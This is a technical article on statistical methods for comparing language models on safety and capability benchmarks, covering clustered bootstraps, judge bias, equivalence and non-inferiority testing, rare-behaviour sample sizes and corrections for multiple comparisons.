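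The third method gives an interval for an evaluation with one answer per item, although the reported score averages five. The fourth fails completely because it gives an interval for the accuracy of a majority vote instead of the average accuracy. If there are only two possible labels and all items are equally hard, a model that is right 70% of the time will be right about 84% of the time by a majority of five.

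Pooling all the answers and redrawing them as if they were independent makes the interval too narrow. The model that always fails the same tenth of the prompts gives 1,000 answers to 100 prompts, but these contain no more information than one answer per prompt. The pooled standard error would be about 1 point instead of 3. *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) derives the variance for six such schemes. Redrawing whole groups came closest to the true variance, while pooling gave a variance that stays too small however much data there is. Redrawing only the answers within a fixed set of items also fails to estimate the total error because it leaves out item noise, so it suits only claims about those particular items.

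To compare two models, the analyst averages each model's answers to an item, subtracts one average from the other, and resamples the items with their differences. The benefit of extra answers varies greatly. One study compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers for several models on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Going from one answer to five narrowed the interval for the difference by 54% for Qwen 3 8B, but by only 3% for Gemma 3 12B, whose gap between the two methods was nearly the same in every run.

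A small pilot can show which case applies. If writing an item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ and collecting an answer costs $c_{\text{answer}}$, the formula for the variance implies that the most efficient number of answers per item is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{answer}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}$$

This gives ten answers per scenario when both kinds of noise are equal and a handwritten scenario costs 100 times as much as an answer. The pilot has to separate the two kinds, because the variance among item averages includes some answer noise. Wang checked this on MATH-500 with five answers per question and found that, without correcting for answer noise, estimates of the paired item noise were off by 70%, even with 2,000 redrawn questions.

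### When every item shares a wording or a judge

In the previous section, each paraphrase belonged to one scenario, so redrawing scenarios took the paraphrases along. A system prompt or a judge is different because it applies to every item. Statisticians call such factors crossed. If *J* judges each score all *N* items, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NJ}$$

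With a single judge, the middle term is $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ regardless of the number of items. An item bootstrap cannot measure this variance because the same judge scored every resampled set.

Suppose judges differ in strictness by a standard deviation of 3 points, and 100 items also give a standard error of 3 points. The true standard error is then 4.2 points, and an interval based on the items alone contains the average over all judges 83% of the time. With 10,000 items, the interval shrinks to a tenth of its width but the judge's error does not change, so coverage falls to 15%. Messing observed the same pattern in judges' scores for pairs of chatbot answers. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but coverage dropped to 78% with 2,000 pairs.

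The obvious remedy is to use several judges and resample them too, but McCullagh proved that no ordinary bootstrap can then get the variance exactly right, even for a simple average over a complete table of items and judges. The unbiased estimate adds the variation between items to the variation between judges and subtracts the residual variation, which is included in both, so it can be negative by chance. McCullagh showed that any estimate of this kind that becomes accurate in large tables must sometimes be negative. A bootstrap variance cannot be negative because it is an average of squares. The proof covers every resampling scheme in which the choice of what to redraw does not depend on the scores. It does not rule out calculating the variance with a formula, and an analyst can set any negative components to zero.

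*The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) showed that an approximate method works well in large data sets. The analyst redraws items and judges separately and keeps the scores that the drawn judges gave the drawn items. This counts the variance not due to items or judges about three times, so the interval is slightly too wide, but the excess hardly matters if items and judges cause most of the variation. Owen applied the method to 100 million Netflix film ratings, with customers and films as the crossed factors. Sunday ratings were only 0.02 points higher than Tuesday ratings on a five-point scale, and the method showed that the difference was real. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to three or more factors, such as items, wordings and judges, by weighting each score by the product of random weights for its item, wording and judge.

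Safety evaluations rarely have enough judges for this. By McCullagh's formulas, redrawing *J* judges captures only $(J-1)/J$ of the judge variance, which is two-thirds with three judges and zero with one. The interval may therefore be too narrow rather than slightly too wide.

### Flipping whole wordings

Market researchers who ask language models to play shoppers have the same problem with wordings. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, showed simulated shoppers several wordings of a message about buying sneakers and several wordings of a message about buying boots, and asked whether they would want the product. To measure false positives, they split 50 sneaker wordings in half and tested for a difference between the halves.

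They first tried two standard tests. The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each message, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each preference. Both treat the shoppers as independent, but a wording that makes one shopper keener tends to make the others keener too. If one half has more inviting wordings, most shoppers will tend to prefer the same message, and the tests will count each of them as separate evidence. With 50 shoppers and five or ten wordings per message, the sign test indicated a difference in 31% to 72% of trials for nine of the ten language models; the tenth always said yes. With ten shoppers the rate was at most 32%, so collecting more shoppers made the problem worse.

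Helm and Priebe replaced these tests with a cluster sign-flip test that treated each wording as a cluster. For each wording, they averaged the difference between the two messages over all shoppers, then randomly flipped the signs of these averages. With 50 shoppers and ten wordings, the test's false-positive rates were between 2% and 8%, which is close to the intended 5% given that each rate was estimated from 200 trials.

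The results with five wordings are less trustworthy because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, as with five discordant items, so an exact test cannot reach p < 0.05. Yet the paper reports that the test detected a preference between sneakers and boots in up to 67% of these trials. Those detections must come from how the program sampled or counted the flips. The paper also claims that enough shoppers will give the test full power with any number of wordings, which cannot be true at the 5% level with five or fewer. An evaluator needs at least six wordings to use this test at that level.

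To apply the test to safety, an evaluator would run both models on every item under each of several system prompts, with the items in place of the shoppers. The false-positive rates above would not apply, because both models would receive the same wordings, whereas the two halves of the sneaker wordings were different texts. A wording that makes both models more cautious by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. Only a wording that affects one model more than the other can distort it.

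### Judges on 141 safety items

Messing measured how much judges matter on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The 141 "items" are answers that four models gave to 36 prompts. Three judges labelled each answer, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repetitions. Messing then split the variance of the average safety score by source:

| Source | Share of variance |
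|---|---|
| Judges differ in overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Each other source | under 5% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%. Leaving out any one judge gave a total between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual judge explains the result. Repeating the same call to the same judge hardly mattered. Across this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the true ones were about two to three times as large.

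Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error but cost nine times as much. The full set of repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the simple design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

The 43.8% is a rough figure because three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary. Judges' strictness matters because a developer who calls a model safer is claiming more than that one judge rated it safer. An evaluator could object that the developer chose the judge on purpose, so its strictness is not due to chance and the score only means "unsafe according to this judge." But if the judge is wrong, the error remains whether it is called noise or bias.

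### Does a judge's bias cancel between two models?

A stronger objection to Messing is that a strict judge is strict with both models, so the bias cancels out when their scores are compared. Owen describes it as a common observation that biases affect overall levels much more than comparisons. Messing's figures cannot settle whether this holds for judges, because they describe an average over four models and do not measure whether judges treat some models differently.

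The reply is correct under one condition. Let $q_1$ be the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, $q_0$ the share of safe answers that it labels safe, and $\theta$ the true unsafe rate. The judge will then report an unsafe rate of

$$p = (1 - q_0) + (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta$$

If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same for both models, the first term cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

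$$p_A - p_B = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

Two equally safe models will then have equal scores on average, so the judge creates no false gap, but it does shrink real ones. With $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_0 = 0.95$, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5 points.

If the judge makes different errors on the two models, the bias no longer cancels. Suppose both models answer 5% of prompts unsafely and the judge catches 80% of the unsafe answers from each. Model A explains its refusals at length, and the judge wrongly flags 8% of its safe answers, compared with 2% of B's. A's reported unsafe rate is then 11.6% and B's is 5.9%. With 1,000 items this false difference is highly significant, and adding items would make it more so.

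Larsen's data show that this can happen with safety labels. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,000 or so answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. By Claude's labels, Llama refused 79.3% of the time and Qwen 81.3%, a gap of 2 points. By the Llama judge's labels, Llama refused 83.1% of the time, and the published totals imply about 91% for Qwen, a gap of almost 8 points. Because the answers were the same, the whole change comes from the judges. The Llama judge's labels favoured Qwen, so bias towards its own model family does not explain the change.

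*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found such favouritism in 9,312 comparisons, in which models from four families judged pairs of answers. For a given candidate family, judges from that family preferred its answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than other judges did. The study measured general preference rather than safety, but a developer risks the same bias if it uses its own model to judge a comparison with a competitor.

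Better modelling can help only if there are several judges. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds an "affinity" term to the model's ability for each combination of judge and model. With one judge, only the sum of the two can be estimated, however many items there are. An evaluator with several judges can at least report the gap between models under each judge and see whether it changes sign, but this will not reveal errors that all the judges share.

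Detecting shared errors requires human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample of answers that people have labelled, then solves the equation above for the true rate by subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate, $1 - q_0$, from the reported unsafe rate and dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. For model A in the example, this gives $(11.6\% - 8\%) / 0.72 = 5\%$, which is the true rate.

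To compare two models, people need to label answers from both, and the analyst needs to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for judge errors may not suit both equally well. The correction also adds uncertainty. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), this correction gave intervals too wide to be useful, while methods that make fuller use of the human labels gave moderately wide intervals with nearly correct coverage.

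The number of human labels therefore limits how small a gap an evaluation can establish. Suppose people check 200 safe answers from each model and find that the judge wrongly flags 5% of them. If both models are unsafe 5% of the time, the corrected gap between them would be uncertain by about ±5 points, even if the judge had scored a million answers and we knew exactly how often it misses unsafe ones.

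## When can an evaluation show that two models are equally safe?

An evaluation can show that two models are about equally safe only if it is precise enough to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Failing to find a significant difference is much weaker evidence, because small evaluations often miss real differences.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

When the analyst keeps scenarios whole, the invented evaluation gives a p-value of 0.25. This does not show that models A and B are equally safe. The corrected interval runs from −9.5 to 54.5 points, so the data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 50 points.

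Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and nearly all of those articles based the conclusion on a non-significant result. A test can rule out differences above a chosen size, but it can't show that a difference is exactly zero.

A non-significant result is easier to interpret next to the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that the evaluation would usually find. A gap is significant at the 5% level if the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly that large, chance will push the estimate below the threshold half the time. To be significant 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

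$$\text{minimum detectable difference} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.80 \times SE$$

With the corrected standard error of 14.2 points, the invented evaluation can reliably detect only gaps of about 40 points or more. Treating the paraphrases as unrelated would have put the figure at 21 points. Kotawala adds that a gap below the minimum detectable difference means only that the benchmark is too small to detect gaps of that size reliably, not that the models are equal.

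### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Equivalence tests come from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The analyst first sets a margin *m*, the largest gap between the models that would not matter. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a true gap of *m* or more and the other to reject a true gap of −*m* or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the analyst concludes that the models are equivalent within ±*m*.

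The two one-sided tests amount to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −*m* and *m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. The true gap can't lie beyond both ends at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

One of the two tests is often enough when deciding whether to release a new model, because the new model is allowed to be safer than the old one. In this non-inferiority test, the analyst subtracts the old model's unsafe rate from the new model's and checks only that the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference is below *m*.

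One set of bootstrap redraws can serve all three purposes. The last column shows the smallest true gap or margin that gives 80% power. For the last two rows, this figure assumes the models are equally safe.

| Claim | What the redrawn gaps must show | Size needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| The models differ | The middle 95% excludes zero | 2.80 standard errors |
| The models are equivalent within ±*m* | The middle 90% lies between −*m* and *m* | 2.93 standard errors |
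| The new model is not worse by more than *m* | The 95th percentile is below *m* | 2.49 standard errors |

Suppose two models disagree on 10% of independent yes-or-no items. Showing that they are equivalent within 2 percentage points would take about 2,140 items, and showing non-inferiority with the same margin would take about 1,550. With 100 items, an equivalence test has 80% power only if the margin is at least about 9 points.

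The number of problems needed to show equivalence is easy to underestimate. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two ways of compressing a model on 1,000 mathematics problems. The two versions scored 0.58 points apart but disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. Singh calculated that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, but used the factor of 2.49, which is correct for the one-sided test. By the formula in Lakens, an equivalence test needs about 3,780 problems and would have only 60% power with 2,730.

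Many comparisons show neither that two models are equivalent nor that they differ. Singh analysed 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals on capability benchmarks. Among the 309 newer ones, 17% showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither.

### Equal on average

A difference can also be significant and still lie within the margin. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's calls. The study preregistered a margin of ±2 points and bootstrapped whole test cases. A scaffold that let the model use simple tools lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.2. The effect was probably real but too small to matter by the study's standard.

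The effects on individual benchmarks and models could be much larger than the pooled effects. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticized the first one's answer also lowered the pooled score by only 0.8 points, but it lowered the score on a bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised the score on a truthfulness benchmark by 4.1. When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, only four of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a third scaffold changed the average score by just 0.2 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An equivalence claim should therefore name the models and the kinds of harm it covers.

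The choice of margin matters as much as the test. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used ±5 points because its tiers of models differed by 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the tests with ±3 and ±7. When researchers have no such basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect. This is poor advice for safety evaluations, because the least precise ones would get the widest margins. The invented evaluation, for example, would get a margin of about 40 points.

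### When a narrow interval makes models look equivalent

Bootstrap intervals that are too narrow do more harm in an equivalence test than in a test for a difference. If two models never disagree on 50 items, the bootstrap interval for their difference runs from 0 to 0. This is harmless in a test for a difference, because the interval contains zero and the analyst doesn't claim a difference. But in an equivalence test the interval fits inside any margin, so the analyst would declare the models equivalent even with a margin of a hundredth of a point.

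Suppose a new model is unsafe on every prompt where the old one is, and on another 2% of prompts. The true gap is 2 percentage points, so a test with a 2-point margin should pass the new model at most 5% of the time. But 36% of 50-item evaluations will include none of the prompts on which the models differ, and the bootstrap will pass the new model in all of them. The 90% Bonett-Price interval here runs from −4.5 to 4.5 points, so the result is correctly inconclusive. Even if the two models agree on every item, it takes at least 149 independent items to rule out an increase of 2 points.

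The cluster bootstrap interval is also far too narrow when there are only a few clusters, which causes the same problem. The analyst should then use a t-interval on the cluster averages or a correlation estimated from earlier results, and will probably find that the evaluation can't show equivalence.

### Kaplan's test of retrained models

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied these ideas to safety. Kaplan fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. A known share of the answers, from 0% to 100%, contained subtly harmful advice. Kaplan mostly compared a model trained on some harmful advice with the same model trained only on correct advice.

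One set of test questions measured self-interest, meaning whether a model declines resources or powers its task does not require. It had 30 stems, each in six paraphrases. A second set of the same size measured whether the model accepts human oversight, and a third had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Each model answered every prompt twice, and another language model labelled the answers. Kaplan calculated intervals by pairing the answers prompt by prompt and resampling whole stems 10,000 times.

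Kaplan first ran a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero even if the judge is biased, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. Across 40 versions of the models, the interval excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight and never for harmful requests, in line with the two expected for each.

A null test of this kind checks only one source of error. Both sets of answers come from one model and the same stems, so the results provide little evidence about whether the intervals allow enough for real differences that vary from stem to stem. The test also doesn't measure the effect of changing equipment. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on a different server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower, with an interval of 0.3 to 5.6 points that excluded zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference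 Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, an earlier study by Kaplan (2026), included a second null test to catch technical faults. That test ran the model through faster software that in theory leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, and it exposed two programming errors.

The minimum detectable change was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. The table shows some self-interest comparisons in which Kaplan found no significant change. Negative numbers mean the first model in the row behaved less safely.

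| Comparison | Change (points) | Minimum detectable change | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful advice against 0% | −1.2 | 3.2 | −2.9 to 0.9 | yes |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% against 0% | −4.7 | 8.0 | −9.2 to 0.3 | no |
| Llama, 0% against the original model | −2.2 | 10.8 | −8.6 to 4.2 | no |

The second row shows why a non-significant result should not count as "no change." Without reasoning, the drop grew with the share of harmful advice, to 15 points at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. The drop of 4.7 points at 25% is therefore probably real, but 30 stems were too few to confirm it.

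The first row does show equivalence, but only for the model with reasoning switched on. With reasoning switched off, the same model, trained on 75% harmful advice, scored 30 points lower than the one trained on correct advice.

This result has other limits. The two models in the first row ran on different servers, and the interval leaves out differences between servers, which reached about 3 points. Percentile intervals from 30 stems are about 5% too narrow, even for bell-shaped data. Kaplan did not fix the margins before measuring. The 5-point margin was a planning figure. For each comparison, the study reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, which is ±2.9 points for the first row.

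*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from declarations of equivalence. Every result falls within some margin, so a margin chosen after seeing the results can always be made wide enough to declare equivalence. The bounds are still useful to a reader who already has a margin in mind. In the earlier study, Kaplan did fix the margin in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale.

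### Rare behaviours

Many safety tests look for behaviour that occurs less than 1% of the time. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each model answers *n* unrelated prompts, detecting the rise with 80% power takes

$$n = 2.80^2 \times \frac{0.004 \times 0.996 + 0.009 \times 0.991}{(0.009 - 0.004)^2} \approx 4{,}050$$

answers per model, or about 4,000, as Kaplan also calculates. Even then, the comparison rests on about 16 harmful answers from one model and 36 from the other. Paraphrases raise the requirement further. In Kaplan's data they multiplied the variance by up to three, which would mean about 12,000 answers per model.

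Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of items. If 200 prompts produce no harmful answer, no redraw will contain one either. Going from 10,000 redraws to a million makes the percentiles more precise but adds no information beyond the 200 answers. Kaplan's 10,000 redraws likewise still come from 30 stems.

The evaluator can get new information only from more prompts, outside knowledge such as earlier results, or prompts that provoke the behaviour more often. If harder prompts raised the two rates tenfold, to 4% and 9%, about 380 answers per model would be enough to detect the difference. The evaluator would then know that one model is less safe on hard prompts, but would need a separate argument that the difference carries over to ordinary use.

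Rare behaviours also need smaller margins. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a model could pass as equivalent even if its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.4% to 2.3%, an almost sixfold increase.

### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Instead of comparing two models, an evaluator can test whether one model's unsafe rate is below a fixed tolerance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed such a test for evaluations in which a judge model labels many answers and people label only a few. The evaluator assumes the model being tested is unsafe and certifies it only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

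By the previous section's formula, a model whose true unsafe rate equals the tolerance $\tau$ would get a reported rate of $p_\tau = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,\tau$, where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are again the shares of unsafe and safe answers that the judge labels correctly. The analyst certifies the model if its reported rate over *N* judged answers is below

$$p_\tau - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_\tau(1-p_\tau)}{N} + \frac{\tau^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{n_{\text{unsafe}}} + \frac{(1-\tau)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{n_{\text{safe}}}}$$

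where $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $n_{\text{safe}}$ are the numbers of unsafe and safe answers in the human-labelled sample. The first term under the root covers chance in the judged answers, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Only the first shrinks as the judge labels more answers.

Using a poor judge can make a model that is within the tolerance less likely to pass than using human labels alone. Suppose a model is unsafe 2% of the time, the tolerance is 5%, the judge labels 10,000 answers, and people label 200, of which four are unsafe. If the judge correctly labels 80% of unsafe answers ($q_1 = 0.80$) and 95% of safe ones ($q_0 = 0.95$), it will report an average unsafe rate of 6.5%, which is above the 5.8% threshold for passing. The paper's power formula gives the model about a 34% chance of passing, compared with 63% for an exact test on the 200 human labels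 alone. With a better judge ($q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.99$), the chance rises to about 94%.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers with safety labels. The rate of wrongful certifications stayed close to the intended 5%, but the test had more power than human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. They also warn that the test's bell-curve approximations are less precise when failures are rare or the human-labelled sample is extremely small. The percentages above are therefore rough, because only four unsafe answers were used to calibrate the judge.

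### Who should have to prove what?

The usual significance test starts from the assumption that two models are equally safe, so a developer who wants to report no difference benefits from a small evaluation. Suppose a new model is unsafe wherever the old one is and on another 10% of prompts. The exact test will miss this difference 79% of the time with 40 independent prompts and almost never with 400.

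A non-inferiority test removes the incentive to use few items, because a safe model is more likely to pass when there are more of them. With a margin of 5 percentage points and 40 items, a new model would fail even if it matched the old one on every item, because the true rate of items on which only the new model is unsafe could still be as high as 7.2%. With 400 items, a new model that is as safe as the old one overall and disagrees with it on 5% of prompts would pass almost every time.

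Whether two models are equally safe can affect a developer's obligations under the EU's Code of Practice. As summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires developers who sign it to have independent evaluators assess a model unless it is "already proven comparably safe" or they cannot find suitable evaluators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models that count as "similarly safe or safer" are also exempt from some publication duties. If a non-significant difference were accepted as proof, developers could more easily get an exemption by running a smaller evaluation, because it would be less likely to detect a real difference.

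The burden of proof should fall on whoever makes the claim. A developer who presents a new model as a safe replacement should have to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new model is not less safe than the old one by more than a set margin. A critic who calls it less safe should have to show a difference. The main objection is that a strict test on a modest budget will hold back some safe models. A developer can respond by setting a wider margin in advance, which at least lets readers see how much extra risk the developer is willing to accept.

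Even a well-run series of non-inferiority tests can let safety decline. If each of five successive models is 1.5 points less safe than the one before, all five could pass with a 2-point margin, and the last would be 7.5 points less safe than the original. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its bounds do not rule out this gradual accumulation. Developers can guard against it by comparing each new model with the same early model or a fixed tolerance.

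## Do published rankings survive reanalysis?

Large gaps between models usually survive a stricter analysis, but small gaps between neighbours in a ranking often do not. Most changes come from correcting for the number of comparisons and keeping related items together. Replacing a formula with a resampling method has rarely changed a conclusion. Nearly all of this evidence comes from capability benchmarks, because few researchers have reanalysed safety rankings.

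### Forty-five comparisons in one table

A ranking of ten models implies 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten are equally safe and the analyst tests every pair at the 5% level, an average of 2.25 pairs (45 × 0.05) will look different by chance. These false positives tend to cluster, because a model that happens to do well on the chosen items will look safer than several others at once. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63%, compared with 90% for 45 independent tests.

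In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated 2,000 evaluations in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. In 19.2% of the evaluations, at least one of the six pairs of models appeared significantly different. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowered this to 4.2%. For 45 pairs, the correction requires p < 0.0011.

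Holm's correction gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare a difference only for the pairs before it.

The later thresholds are looser, but this does not cause extra false positives. Suppose 20 of the 45 pairs do not truly differ. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has passed at most the 25 real differences, so the threshold is at most 0.05/20. The chance that any of the 20 p-values falls below this threshold is at most 20 × 0.05/20, or 5%, however strongly the comparisons are correlated.

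An analyst can instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of false claims among all the differences declared. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest of *m* p-values satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and declares the *k* smallest significant. This suits a first screening, where two false claims among 40 may be acceptable. A developer who will publicize one particular comparison should use Holm's correction, because readers of that claim gain nothing from the other 39 being right.

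Both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections make significance hard to reach in small evaluations. Six discordant items or scenarios that all favor the same model are enough for p < 0.05 in a single exact test, but the strictest of the 45 comparisons among ten models requires 11. With only ten scenarios, a cluster sign-flip test with Holm's correction therefore cannot separate any pair of models, however large the gaps are. Using too few random shuffles can also rule out significance. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, and multiplying it by 45 gives 0.09, so no pair could be significant.

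Repeated testing is another problem for growing leaderboards, because their operators test again whenever a model arrives. Kotawala calculated that using a threshold that stays valid under continuous testing roughly doubles the number of questions needed.

### The largest gap in each shuffle

The statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed resampling methods that correct for many comparisons at once. For a table of models tested on the same items, the permutation version works as follows:

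1. In each cluster, shuffle the model labels at random, moving all of a model's results in that cluster together.
2. Compute every model's average score, and record the largest gap between any two models.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. For each pair, count the shuffles in which the largest gap was at least as large as the pair's real gap. This share, with the usual added 1, is the corrected p-value.

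Two models count as different only if the gap between them exceeds the largest gap that chance produces anywhere in the table. Shuffling also preserves the correlation between comparisons that share a model, which the Bonferroni correction doesn't account for. For ordinary rankings the benefit is small. With ten equally noisy models and normally distributed averages, a gap must exceed 3.16 standard errors instead of Bonferroni's 3.26, so the test needs about 6% fewer items.

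The benefit can be much larger when there are few clusters. Suppose one model fails all ten scenarios and nine others fail none. An exact test of the failing model against any other gives p = 0.002, which is not significant after correcting for 45 comparisons. But if the analyst shuffles all ten model labels within each scenario, the ten failures land on a single model only about once in a billion shuffles. This method has more power because it uses the results of all ten models.

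The permutation test's guarantee requires all the models to be interchangeable. If two models fail often and eight almost never do, shuffling spreads the failures over all ten and understates how much the gap between the two that fail often varies. A bootstrap version avoids this problem. The analyst resamples whole clusters, subtracts each pair's observed gap from its resampled gap, divides by the standard error, and records the largest result across pairs. With few clusters, though, it will produce too many false positives, like other cluster bootstraps.

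In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) used a test similar to the permutation version to compare the efficiency of code written by 13 models. They shuffled which model had written which program within each combination of problem and programming language, and measured the spread of the models' overall strengths, estimated from head-to-head wins, instead of the largest gap. For memory use on 99 problems, the test gave p = 0.09, so there was no clear evidence that the models differed at all.

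To find which pairs differed, Rua and colleagues bootstrapped whole problems and applied Holm's correction to the 78 pairs. They found that 42 pairs differed in speed on the 99 problems and 21 on a second set of ten. The 21 results are less trustworthy because a sign-flip test on those ten problems would have found no differences. Its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0006 for 78 pairs.

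### Grouping questions by document or subject

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulations. A paired bootstrap that resampled individual questions found that 36 of the 66 pairs of models differed at p < 0.05. But the questions came from only 34 documents, and some questions required comparing two documents. Pall merged documents that shared a question into 27 clusters and resampled those instead. Eight pairs lost significance and one gained it, which left 29 significant pairs.

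The Bonferroni correction had a larger effect. Of the 36 pairs, 15 or 16 remained significant, depending on the random seed, because one pair's p-value was almost exactly at the threshold of 0.00076. Of the 29 pairs from the clustered analysis, 11 remained significant.

Even the clustered counts may be too high. The five largest clusters hold 60% of the questions. If questions from the same cluster agree strongly, the 27 clusters carry only about as much information as 11 clusters of equal size, and cluster bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few clusters.

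The choice of scoring rule changed the ranking far more than the choice of test. Pall scored the same answers by strict text matching and by a judge model, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.27. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth under text matching and first under the judge model. Resampling the questions or documents cannot reveal this effect, just as it cannot reveal the effect of relying on a single judge.

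On MMLU-Pro, clustering by subject makes a large difference for some pairs of models but not for others. The fifth and sixth models in Kotawala's top ten are 1.9 points apart, and the exact test gives p = 0.00006. The design effect for this pair is 6.7, so accounting for clustering reduces the gap from about 4 standard errors to 1.55, and p rises to 0.12.

The fourth and fifth models are 6.6 points apart, the largest gap between neighbours in the top ten. Clustering by subject reduces this gap from almost 15 standard errors to 2.6. The seventh and eighth models are 0.9 points apart, and their gap stays at about 4.5 standard errors because they mostly fail the same questions and their differences are not clustered by subject. The smaller gap is therefore more certain than the larger one, the opposite of what a reader would guess from the overall scores.

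### With and without item-level results

Mandujano Reyes also analysed six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The best and worst were only 5.3 points apart. At the 5% level, the unpaired and paired tests each detected five differences among the 15 pairs.

Pairing lowered the typical standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of significant gaps stayed the same. This is because five gaps were at least 3.3 points, large enough to be significant under either test, and the next largest was about 2.5 points, right at the paired test's threshold. The benefit of pairing is clearer in a single test of whether all six models were equal, where the p-value fell from 0.013 to 0.0005 once the test accounted for the shared questions.

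Three of the five differences remained significant after Bonferroni and Holm corrections. Mandujano Reyes then fitted a mixed model, a regression with random effects for subjects and questions, and only two remained significant. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

This mixed model does not fully correct the gaps for clustering. Its subject effects raise or lower all six models' scores equally, so they cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. It does not account for models' relative strengths varying by subject, and that variation produced the large design effects in Kotawala's analysis of the same benchmark. The three surviving differences might therefore not withstand a cluster bootstrap over subjects.

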